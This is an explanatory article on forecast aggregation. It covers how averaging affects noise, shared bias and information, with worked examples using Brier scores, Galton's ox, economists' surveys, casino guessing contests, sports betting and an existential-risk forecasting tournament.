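# Does averaging forecasts remove only noise? Bias, information and noise in forecast aggregation

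## Forecasts, averages and the three components of accuracy

Forecast aggregation means turning several forecasts of one question into a single forecast. An aggregator is any rule or institution that does this, such as a plain average, a betting market, or a statistical model that gives some people more weight than others. Central banks average economists' predictions of inflation, and business websites average analysts' predictions of company earnings. The average is usually closer to the truth than a typical single forecast, a pattern popularly known as "the wisdom of crowds". The reason is less obvious. Averaging might cancel random errors, correct a bias in people's judgment, or combine what different people know.

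The best-known example of combining people's estimates comes from the statistician Francis Galton, who in 1907 analysed the entries in a competition to guess the weight of an ox. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, dates the wide acceptance of combining forecasts to a 1969 article by J. M. Bates and C. W. J. Granger. Much of the research since then has compared aggregators by their error scores. More recently, researchers have also asked why an aggregator succeeds, which requires dividing accuracy into components.

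### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is. The Good Judgment Project was a research team with thousands of forecasters in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. On September 1, 2011, it asked whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of that year. Serbia did not, but a forecast of 0.3 was neither right nor wrong in the everyday sense, so researchers need a score that gives partial credit.

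The usual choice goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the difference between forecast and outcome, square it, and average over all the questions. The forecast of 0.3 for Serbia scores 0.3² = 0.09. A forecaster who says 0.5 and 0.7 for two events that both happen scores 0.25 on one and 0.09 on the other, for a Brier score of 0.17. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anybody can get 0.25 by saying 0.5 every time. (Brier himself added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores ran from 0 to 2 and need halving before a comparison with modern ones.)

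Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to play the system, and squaring does the trick. Take a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 and wonders which number p to report. The score to expect is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest when p is 0.7, the honest answer. Without the square the incentive changes. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, points out that a score built on absolute differences would reward extreme predictions, and in this case the best report would be 1.

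A second way to judge forecasts is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days when she gives a 20% chance of rain, on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance, and so on. Brier's article includes a set of 85 rain forecasts that were not calibrated. It rained half the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 29% of the time when they put it between 40% and 59%.

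Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, though. In a place where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. That 0.3 is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at about 0.095, because the forecasters could tell some of the wet occasions from the dry ones.

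### Mean, median and the choice of scale

The mean of several forecasts is their sum divided by their number. The median is the middle forecast when they are ranked. Galton preferred the median, and reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds for an ox that weighed 1,198. Wallis checked Galton's papers and found copying errors in both figures. The median of the 787 legible entries was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197 pounds after slaughter and dressing. The mean of the entries was also 1,197 pounds, so it had no error.

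Galton's ox is a single case, so it can't show whether the mean or the median is better in general. Dietrich and List (2026) explain in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the median has a clear advantage when a few answers are absurd. A guess of a million pounds, for example, would have more than doubled Galton's mean without disturbing his median. The danger is smaller with probabilities, which can't go above 1 or below 0.

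The choice of scale matters more for probabilities. Dietrich and List observe that an average has a meaning of its own only if that choice is not arbitrary. Averaging temperatures in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first. But averaging estimates of an earthquake's severity gives different results on a linear scale and a logarithmic one. Averages of probabilities also depend on the scale. One can average the probabilities as they stand, which is what "simple average" will mean unless another scale is named. Or one can first convert them to the probit scale by applying the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.6 becomes about 0.25, and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. This scale has no upper or lower limit, so it stretches out the differences near 0 and 1. The mean on this scale, converted back to a probability, is the probit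 average.

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.99. The simple average is about 0.70. The probit average is about 0.81, because the probit scale stretches probabilities near 0 and 1 and so gives the confident forecaster more influence. The median is 0.6 on either scale.

### Three components, with two coins

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, separate these reasons with a statistical model and use a game to introduce its three components. In each round, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The base rate is 0.25, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses and reasons correctly says 0.25 in every round.

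A forecaster who sees the first toss says 0 after tails, because two heads are then impossible, and 0.5 after heads, because the outcome then depends on the second toss. Her forecasts vary from round to round, and this variation is useful because it is correlated with the outcome. This useful variation is information, measured by the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which is 0.0625 here. The variance of her forecasts is also 0.0625, because they change only in response to real evidence.

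Another forecaster also sees the first toss but believes that the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. He says 0 after tails and 0.6 after heads, so his forecasts average 0.3, above the base rate of 0.25. This is bias, a systematic error that makes forecasts too high or too low on average over many rounds. If he had seen nothing, he would have said 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 every time.

A noisy forecaster sees a toss from an unrelated game and mistakes it for evidence. She says 0 or 0.5, as the informed forecaster does, and her average of 0.25 is exactly right. But her forecasts vary independently of the outcome, and this kind of variation is noise.

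Most people's forecasts contain both information and noise. Satopää and colleagues therefore add a forecaster who learns the results of two tosses, one from the real game and one from elsewhere, and believes that both count. He forecasts 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. His forecasts have a variance of 0.1875 and a covariance with the outcome of 0.0625. The covariance measures his information, which is the same as the informed forecaster's, and the remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

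These numbers connect directly to the Brier score. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, sets out an identity from 1982 by which the Brier score equals the variance of the forecasts, plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice their covariance, plus the squared bias. Since the variance of the forecasts is information plus noise, the identity shortens to

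Brier score = variance of outcomes − information + noise + bias².

In the coin game the variance of the outcomes is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the scores follow.

| What the forecaster goes by | Forecasts | Average forecast | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the base rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| The first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
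| The first toss, with heads at 0.6 | 0 or 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| An unrelated toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| One real toss and one unrelated toss | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The last two forecasters have the same score, and both would have done better to ignore everything they saw and forecast 0.25. But only the last forecaster has any information about the outcome. Removing the noise would lower that forecaster's score to 0.125 and the other's only to 0.1875.

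In the biased forecaster's row, the covariance formula gives him some noise and slightly more information than the informed forecaster, even though he saw the same toss as her and no irrelevant one. Satopää and colleagues, by contrast, describe him as free of noise. The formula gives a different result because his error also widens the range of his forecasts from 0–0.5 to 0–0.6, which changes the other two components on the probability scale. The full model avoids this by defining the components on an unbounded scale, where a shift in bias doesn't change information or noise.

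Nobody can look up what each forecaster knew when making a real forecast, as they can look up who saw which toss in the coin game. For a single event, it is also arguably impossible to tell bias from noise. A forecast of 0.6 for something that did not happen might reflect a lasting tendency to overestimate or a one-time error. To estimate the amounts of bias and noise, researchers need the same kind of forecast on many questions with known outcomes.

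### The claim, in two strengths

After studying individual forecasters, the same four researchers studied aggregators. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues concluded from the geopolitical tournament data that simple averaging "works almost entirely by reducing noise". People state this idea in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The weak form is that averaging cuts noise relative to the typical forecaster in the crowd, unless all the members make the same random errors at the same time, but need not cut bias or add information. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described something like this in an interview that appears in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). If you put twelve insurance underwriters on the same risk, he said, "you would eliminate the noise. You would be left with bias", although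 averaging only twelve judgments would reduce the noise, not eliminate it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a more careful version for panels such as those that assess job candidates, in which the noise averages away and whatever the judges have in common stays.

The strong form of the claim is that averaging leaves bias and information unchanged, so the whole gain comes from reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues write that, "broadly speaking", the probit average "preserves forecasters' level of bias and information". They do not say this of the simple average of probabilities, which added some bias in their data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) leans toward the strong form when it says that averaging cancels errors "while preserving shared signal", but it also warns that a crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen member is often modest.

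A crowd whose average is more biased than its typical member would refute the strong form but not the weak form. The strong form is also harder to test than it looks, because its truth depends partly on what "information" means. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää (2017) imagines two calibrated doctors. One has seen only a patient's MRI scan and the other only the blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Their average is also 0.9, but someone who had seen both results would give a higher probability. The average therefore keeps all the information if that means what a typical doctor's forecast contains, but not if it means what the two doctors know between them. The covariance in the coin game measures information in the first sense.

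The scale used for averaging also matters. On that scale, the average's mean level over many questions must equal that of the typical forecast, because the mean of the averages is the average of the means. On any other scale, the two levels can differ. The three forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.99 gave 0.70 when averaged as probabilities and 0.81 when averaged on the probit scale. If such gaps ran in the same direction over hundreds of questions, at most one of the two averages could have the typical forecaster's bias. Satopää and colleagues make their strong claim about a probit average, within a model that also measures bias and information on a probit scale, so some of the agreement follows from arithmetic, whatever the forecasts were.

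## Noise: how much of it an average removes

The error left in an average of forecasts depends on the number of forecasters, their bias, and how correlated their errors are. A short formula includes all three and holds for forecasts on any subject.

Suppose K people forecast the same number, and call the difference between a forecast and the truth its error. The error of the average forecast is the average of the K errors. Over many questions, each person's error has a mean, which is that person's bias, and a variance, which measures how much the error varies around its mean. The errors of any two people also have a covariance, which is positive if the two tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions.

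The expected square of any random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. The mean of the averaged error is just the average of the biases. Its variance takes one more step. The sum of K errors has a variance made up of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of people, and dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K². This gives

expected squared error = (mean bias)² + (average variance)/K + (1 − 1/K) × (average covariance).

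If forecasters all have a bias of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 (a variance of 100), and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.3, the covariance of those errors is 0.3 × 10 × 10 = 30.

| Forecasters | Squared bias | Variance term | Covariance term | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 125 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 15 | 90 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 24 | 69 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 | 27 | 62 |
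| 100 | 25 | 1 | 29.7 | 55.7 |
| No limit | 25 | 0 | 30 | 55 |

### The floor and the diminishing return

The error in the table never falls below 55, however many forecasters join. Bias accounts for 25 of this and covariance for 30. Forecasters' errors covary because they read the same news and use similar models, and also because unforeseeable events affect the outcome they are all forecasting. If an unforeseeable factory fire cuts output, everyone's forecast of output is too high. The covariance therefore includes both shared noise and unpredictability, and adding forecasters removes neither. *Decision System Engineering* points out that random error shared by all the judges acts exactly like a shared bias in an average.

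The same paper expresses the effect of correlation as an equivalent number of independent judges. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging K judges reduces variation only as much as averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 3.3. At 0.9, twelve are equivalent to 1.1.

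The first few forecasters provide most of the benefit of averaging. In the example, averaging can remove at most 70 of the original 125. Two forecasters remove half of that 70, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%. These shares do not depend on the bias, variance or correlation, because K forecasters always remove 1 − 1/K of what averaging can remove. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, prove that the same pattern holds when forecasters are not equally good or equally correlated, provided that results are averaged over all possible groups of a given size. They calculate that the eleventh forecaster adds 1.8% of what the second one added. Particular groups can still differ a great deal, and a lucky choice of five forecasters may beat a typical group of twenty.

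All of this is arithmetic, but we need evidence from real forecasters to know how large the bias and the correlation are, and how much averaging helps.

### Never worse than the average member

Another piece of arithmetic applies to a single question and needs no assumptions about bias or correlation. Write each person's error as the error of the average plus that person's distance from the average. Square both sides and take the mean over the crowd. The cross term vanishes, because distances from an average sum to zero, and what remains is

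squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts.

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. The political scientist Scott Page called this the diversity prediction theorem. Because a variance can't be negative, the average forecast can't have a larger squared error than the individual forecasts have on average. This is true of any set of forecasts, even random numbers.

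A more diverse crowd is not necessarily more accurate, although the name may suggest it. More spread also means larger individual errors, so the two terms on the right usually rise together. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found in decades of economists' forecasts of US gross domestic product that the error of the average tended to be larger when the economists disagreed more, although the relationship was weak.

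An average can also meet this guarantee and still be less accurate than most of its members. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people guess 98, 99, 101, 102 and 150. Their average is 110, with a squared error of 100. The guarantee holds because the members' squared errors average 502, yet four of the five people are closer than the average, and the best of them missed by only 1. Reia and Fontanari found a real case in which about 85% of 39 economists were closer than the mean because four others were very far off.

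Some of the average's advantage also comes from squaring the errors. Two forecasters bracket the truth when one is too high and the other too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that the average of two forecasts beats a random choice between them when they bracket the truth and otherwise only equals it. This holds for absolute error. If the truth is 100 and the forecasts are 110 and 130, their average misses by 20, and so does a randomly chosen forecaster on average. But the squared error is 400 for the average and, on average, 500 for the random choice. Averaging does not reduce the expected absolute error here, but it removes the risk of picking the worse forecast, which lowers the expected squared error.

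For probabilities, the guarantee covers the Brier score of the simple average but not that of the probit average. In the previous section's example, the three members forecast 0.5, 0.6 and 0.99. If the event does not happen, their Brier scores average 0.53. The simple average of 0.70 scores 0.49, but the probit average of 0.81 scores about 0.65, which is worse than the members' average, because the very confident forecaster was wrong and had the most influence.

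### When a crowd is wise

Beating a randomly chosen member is an easy test for an average, because somebody who wanted a single forecast would look for a person with a good record and might find one. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) accounts for this by allowing some members to be more likely to be drawn than others. It defines a crowd as wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has an expected squared error no larger than that of one member drawn at random in this way.

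Their exact condition is an inequality whose two sides each contain the four terms of the Brier score identity from the previous section. On one side, the terms are calculated for the weighted average, so they depend on the covariances between members. On the other side, they are calculated for each member separately and weighted by the chance of drawing that member.

If the weights equal the chances of selection, the crowd always passes the test. A simple average can fail it against someone skilled at choosing members. Suppose that nine members are like those in the table and the tenth is an unbiased expert whose errors have a standard deviation of 6 and a correlation of 0.3 with everyone else's. The expert's expected squared error is 36, against 125 for each of the others and about 54 for the simple average of all ten. A person choosing one member would have to pick the expert about 79%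 of the time to match the average. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude more generally that averaging is almost always better, even when the members are biased, unless one can identify the best member with near certainty. Such certainty is rare. According to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), people often judge expertise by poor signs, such as confidence and talkativeness.

A crowd can be "wise" in this sense without being accurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which participants made systematically biased predictions. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it was still better than its members in every version of the experiment.

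Their other result concerns whom to add to a crowd. In the formula, negatively correlated errors are better than the independent ones people often recommend, because forecasters' misses then tend to offset one another. Economists' errors are almost never negatively correlated, and Diebold and colleagues expect positive correlation because forecasters rely on overlapping information. Even so, adding a less accurate forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can help more than adding a more accurate one whose errors are similar to theirs. The average of the ten forecasters in the table has an error of 62. An eleventh of the same kind lowers it to 61.4. A much worse forecaster, with the same bias and a standard deviation of 15 but errors unrelated to the others', lowers it to 57.4.

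### Asking the same person again

Forecasts vary within a crowd for two reasons. One person may give different answers to the same question on different days, which Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call occasion noise. People also differ from each other in lasting ways. Some consistently give higher numbers than their colleagues, and some react in their own way to a certain kind of case. Kahneman counts these differences as noise too, while *Decision System Engineering* counts them as part of each judge's bias. Both descriptions make sense, because a habit of guessing high is a bias in one person, but when members of a crowd have different habits, averaging cancels them as it cancels random error.

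The distinction matters in practice because a person can average several of their own guesses, which removes occasion noise but leaves that person's habits in place. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) measured the difference with data from a Dutch casino chain. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could guess the number of small objects, such as imitation pearls, in a large container. The closest guesses shared €100,000. The three contests drew about 1.2 million guesses, and each year some 60,000 players guessed more than once.

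A minority of enormous guesses made the plain mean at least 346% too high every year, and only 10% to 14% of individual guesses were worse. The researchers therefore took logarithms before averaging, which made the distribution roughly normal. On that scale, the mean squared error in 2013 was 3.12 for players' first guesses, 2.73 for their second guesses, and 2.47 for the average of the two. The other years were similar. Averaging in a second guess therefore helps, though the lower error of the second guesses suggests that part of the improvement comes from learning.

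Asking somebody else helps more. The average of five guesses by one player was about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.4 to 1.7 different players. Ten guesses by one player were worth 1.6 to 2.0 players. (The fractions come from a formula, which gives the number of people whose average would have the same expected error.)

To explain the limit, van Dolder and van den Assem split each error into a bias common to everyone, a personal bias that varies between people with variance τ², and occasion noise with variance σ². An endless series of guesses by one player removes σ² and leaves the common bias and τ². If T different players guess once each, the common bias stays as well, but everything else shrinks to (τ² + σ²)/T. The two methods are equally accurate when

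T = 1 + σ²/τ².

The researchers shuffled the order of each player's guesses to remove the effect of learning, and estimated this T at between 1.46 and 1.57. The variance of personal bias was therefore about twice that of occasion noise. Averaging any number of guesses from one player would remove at most about a third of the variance, while averaging one guess each from two players would remove half.

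A person's second guess is more useful after a delay. Averaging two guesses made at the same time reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%, while averaging two made more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30%. Over the same range of delays, the correlation between a player's two guesses fell from above 0.8 to about 0.5. The players chose their own delays, so some of this may reflect differences between the players who came back sooner and later. The researchers estimated that even with unlimited guesses and unlimited delays, averaging one player's guesses would not reduce error quite as much as averaging the guesses of two players.

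### How large the gain is in practice

Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters have predicted US growth, inflation and other indicators every quarter since 1968. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, treated the survey as 15,455 contests with an average of 35 participants. The mean forecast missed by about 20% of the true value, compared with 22% for a randomly chosen economist and 15% for the most accurate one in each contest. The mean beat most of the participants in 67% of the contests and all of them in only 1.5%. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari conclude that the crowd's reputation for accuracy comes mostly from people remembering its successes, such as Galton's ox, and forgetting the rest.

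An improvement from 22% to 20% is modest, but the winner's 15% is an unfair target because the winner changes from contest to contest and nobody knows in advance who it will be. In about 3% of the contests, the crowd's error was larger than the true value itself, which can easily happen when that value is close to zero, and these cases raise all the averages.

Diebold and colleagues used the same survey but measured squared errors in percentage points, and they looked at growth and inflation separately. At the shortest horizon, averaging fifteen economists lowered the expected squared error by about 18% for growth and 39% for inflation, which makes the typical miss roughly 10% and 22% smaller. Five to ten economists were enough for nearly all of the gain. Averaging helped more with inflation because economists disagree more about it, and their errors are less correlated (about 0.6, compared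 with 0.8 for growth). The method assumes that forecasts have no bias, so it counts any bias the economists share as correlation.

An average can also rank low in single contests and still have a good record over many. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to nearly 2,000 people online. They took the median as the crowd's answer to numerical questions and the most popular choice for the others. The crowd did better than about 65% of individuals on a single question, much like the economists' average, and better than about 85% over all twenty questions on a subject. Its small advantages added up because it rarely did badly, while even the best individuals sometimes did. Most of the questions tested knowledge or perception, and only five of the subjects involved predictions. But the same reasoning applies to forecasting,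 since anyone who relies on forecasts repeatedly should care more about the long record than about single results.

Reia and Fontanari tested how much better the economists' average could have been if their errors had been independent. In 8,650 contests from the survey, they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who disagreed just as much, but whose forecasts were centred on the truth and had independent errors. The simulated average beat most of its members in 99.8% of the contests, compared with 66.8% for the real average. In the forecasts of gross domestic product, its error was about a tenth of the real average's.

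Reia and Fontanari take the gap as evidence that the economists were biased. They found that in about 85% of the contests, the average was further from the truth than would be plausible if the forecasters were independent and unbiased. But they tested each contest separately, and one outcome isn't enough to distinguish bias from a one-time error such as missing a recession. Their comparison shows that the economists shared a lot of error, but not how much of it was bias.

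## Bias: errors that forecasters share, and the pull toward one half

Researchers seem to disagree about whether averaging reduces bias, mostly because a bias can be personal or shared. Kahneman said that his twelve underwriters would "be left with bias", while Herzog and Hertwig (2009) write in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* that "both systematic and random errors tend to cancel out across individuals". Gaertig and Simmons (2021) write in *The Psychology of Second Guesses* that the biases that cancel are "idiosyncratic", meaning particular to individual people.

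### Personal and shared bias

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast how long building projects will take. Over many projects, Ana's forecasts are 10 weeks too long on average and Ben's are 6 weeks too short. If they average their forecasts, the result is 2 weeks too long on average. This is much less biased than either person's forecasts, whose biases have an average size of 8 weeks, ignoring direction. But averaging doesn't change their mean bias, which was already (10 − 6)/2 = 2 weeks.

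If Ben's forecasts were 6 weeks too long instead, the mean bias would be 8 weeks, and the average would be 8 weeks too long. Squaring the biases shows how much averaging removes in each case. The mean of 10² and 6² is 68 whichever way Ben leans, and it always divides into two parts:

average squared bias = (mean bias)² + variance of the biases.

Averaging forecasts removes the variance of the forecasters' errors and leaves the square of their mean error. Ana and Ben's average squared error is 68. Averaging removes 64 of this when they err in opposite directions, but only 4 when they err in the same direction.

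In a larger crowd, the shared bias is the mean of the members' biases, and a personal bias is the difference between one member's bias and that mean. The casino visitors in the previous section had both kinds. Asking more visitors reduced the effect of personal biases but not of the shared one.

Unequal weights can reduce bias more than equal weights if someone knows the biases. With a weight of 3/8 for Ana and 5/8 for Ben, their opposite biases cancel completely. But if both forecasts are too long, any weighted average of them has a bias of at least Ben's 6 weeks.

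In the BIN model, "bias" means only the systematic error that a group's members share, because expected bias is the same for all of them. Opposite habits like Ana's and Ben's therefore count as noise. When Satopää and colleagues conclude that a probit average preserves bias, they mean this shared bias.

### Bracketing

Opposite errors help because they put forecasts on both sides of the truth, so that they "bracket" it. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll introduced the term and showed in experiments that people often miss the benefit of bracketing, wrongly believing that the average of two judges' estimates is no more accurate than the average judge.

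When two guesses bracket the truth, averaging them instead of choosing one at random lowers the expected absolute error by the smaller of the two errors. If the truth is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 80, averaging lowers the expected error by 10, from 15 to 5.

Shared bias makes two forecasts less likely to bracket the truth, meaning that one is too high and the other too low. Two unbiased forecasters with independent, normally distributed errors bracket the truth half the time. If both have the same bias, equal to the standard deviation of their errors, the rate falls to 27%. If that bias is twice as large, the rate falls to 4%. Opposite biases of one standard deviation each raise the rate to 73%. This is one reason for Soll's advice, in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, to look for people with different information and training.

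Herzog and Hertwig measured how often bracketing happens by asking 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. Two students' estimates bracketed the true date 17.6% of the time, far below the 50% that independent, unbiased errors would give. Averaging one student's estimate with another's still reduced the error by about 7%. When students simply guessed again, their own two estimates bracketed the true date 7.9% of the time. The rate was 13.6% for students told to assume their first estimate was wrong and to think of reasons why.

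The low rate between students shows that they tended to miss in the same direction on the same event, but not that they shared a bias over the whole set. For example, if they dated 16th-century events too late and 19th-century events too early, they would share errors on every question, but those errors could still average out to zero.

Bracketing also affects whether somebody with two opinions should average them or pick one. Soll and Larrick (2009) modeled this choice using the probability of picking the better judge, the difference in accuracy between the judges, and how redundant their errors are. They found that averaging was usually more effective. Suppose, for example, that one judge always misses by 10 and the other by 20, and they bracket the truth with probability b. Averaging gives an expected error of 15 − 10b. Picking the better judge with probability p gives 20 − 10p, so picking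 is better only if p is greater than 0.5 + b. At the Basel bracketing rate of 17.6%, a person would have to pick the better judge more than two times in three, even though that judge is twice as accurate.

### Betting on favourites

Sports betting provides some of the clearest evidence of shared bias. A bet against a point spread is a bet on the margin of victory. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, give the example of a strong basketball team, the Toronto Raptors, playing the weaker Orlando Magic with a spread of 10 points. A bet on the Raptors pays only if they win by more than 10, while a bet on the Magic pays if they win or lose by less than 10. If the spread is accurate, the two bets are about equally likely to pay.

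When spreads are accurate, somebody who always bets on the favourite still wins about half the time, so a preference for favourites does little harm. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) made that preference costly by moving the spreads against the favourites, so that a wise crowd would have chosen mostly underdogs. American football fans wagered more than $20,000 against these spreads on professional games over a season.

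The fans instead chose the favourite 89% of the time, according to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a University of Chicago press release about the study. When the researchers warned bettors that the spreads had gone up, they still chose it 83% of the time. The bias also grew as the season went on, although the bettors could see how their predictions turned out.

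Simmons explains the mistake in Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. People first ask who will win, an easier question whose answer is usually the favourite, and they rarely abandon that first impression. He saw the same bias in a contest at the Wharton business school, where all his colleagues predicted significantly more favourites than underdogs. Because they all shared the bias, averaging their predictions couldn't cancel it.

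A majority vote can make such a bias larger. Walker and colleagues showed 248 people statistics for anonymous basketball teams and asked them to predict games against a spread. The participants chose the favourite 64% of the time, but the majority chose the favourite in 34 of 44 games, or 77%. Favourites beat the spread in 26 of the 44 games, so a mild preference for them was defensible. But participants were no more likely to choose favourites that beat the spread than favourites that did not.

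Shank's *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* finds that in real betting on American football, the favourite's share of the wagers rises as more people bet. The extra bettors may not be the cause, because games that attract many bets may differ from others in other ways. Still, one would expect the share to fall if larger crowds corrected the bias towards favourites.

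Simmons and colleagues found that fans' predictions were unbiased and more accurate when the fans estimated the margin of victory instead of choosing a side. A margin estimate still implies a bet, since a fan who expects the favourite to win by 4 points when the spread is 6.5 should bet on the underdog. But to estimate the margin, the fan has to think about the size of the win, which the first impression leaves out.

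### A panel that missed in the same direction

Experienced forecasters share errors too. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people about threats to humanity and related trends in technology. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for the top 2% of its forecasters each year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are now known.

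Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The median of a combined crowd lies between the medians of its two groups, so the combined median would still have been at least $3 too low. The groups' median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes, and the combined median would have been at least 32 times that.

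Both groups also underestimated AI progress. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

Taking the median still improved accuracy over the full set of resolved questions, by about one standard deviation compared with individual participants. Aggregation can therefore remove a lot of error overall while leaving large shared errors on particular subjects.

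It is harder to say whether these errors were bias. The four AI questions all depended on the same rapid progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The errors also ran in opposite directions. Forecasters expected too much progress on climate and too little on AI, so these errors would partly cancel if bias were measured over all the technology questions together.

### How averaging probabilities can create bias

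An average of probabilities can be biased even when the forecasters share no bias on the probit scale. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 95% of the time, so the right forecast is 0.95, which is about 1.645 on the probit scale. Suppose too that the forecasters' errors on that scale are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

A forecaster who is one standard deviation too high says 0.996, and one who is equally far too low says 0.74. The two errors are the same size on the probit scale, but as probabilities the first is 0.05 too high and the second 0.21 too low. Their mean is 0.87. For a large crowd with normally distributed errors, the mean probability tends to

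Φ(m/√(1 + s²)),

where m is the right answer on the probit scale, s is the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts the result back to a probability. Here m/√(1 + s²) is 1.645/√2, or about 1.16, which gives a probability of 0.88. The probit average tends to 0.95, because the errors cancel on the scale where they are symmetric.

| Right answer | Forecast one standard deviation too low | Forecast one standard deviation too high | Simple average of a large crowd | Probit average of a large crowd |
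|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.996 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.9996 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The pull is always toward one half, and it doesn't go away as the crowd grows. Less noisy forecasters would reduce it. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the simple average would be 0.93 when the right answer is 0.95.

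Whether averaging creates this bias or only reveals it depends on the scale used to measure it. On the probit scale, averaging creates it, since the individual forecasters are unbiased but their simple average is biased. On the probability scale, a single forecaster's answers to many such questions also average 0.88, because noise has already moved them toward one half. Averaging removes the scatter but leaves that shift in place.

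The simple average still scores far better than a single forecaster. When the right answer is 0.95, the expected Brier score is about 0.081 for a single forecaster, 0.053 for the simple average of a large crowd, and 0.0475, the best possible score, for the probit average. The simple average therefore achieves about 84% of the possible improvement over a single forecaster.

These figures depend on errors being symmetric on the probit scale, and real forecasters' errors may not be. But errors can't be fully symmetric on the probability scale either, unless they are small. When the right answer is 0.95, a forecast can be up to 0.95 too low but at most 0.05 too high.

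### Two reasons for an average to be too cautious

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron and colleagues (2014) use this effect to explain why extremizing averaged probabilities (moving them away from one half, toward 0 or 1) often makes them more accurate. One reason is that the probability scale is compressed at its ends, as in the example above. This reason concerns noise, because forecasts without random error would have no scatter for the scale to distort.

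The other reason is that forecasters know they have seen only part of the evidence. Each sensibly avoids a confident forecast, so the average is also close to one half, even if their combined evidence would justify confidence. This effect comes from dispersed information and would occur even if the forecasts contained no noise.

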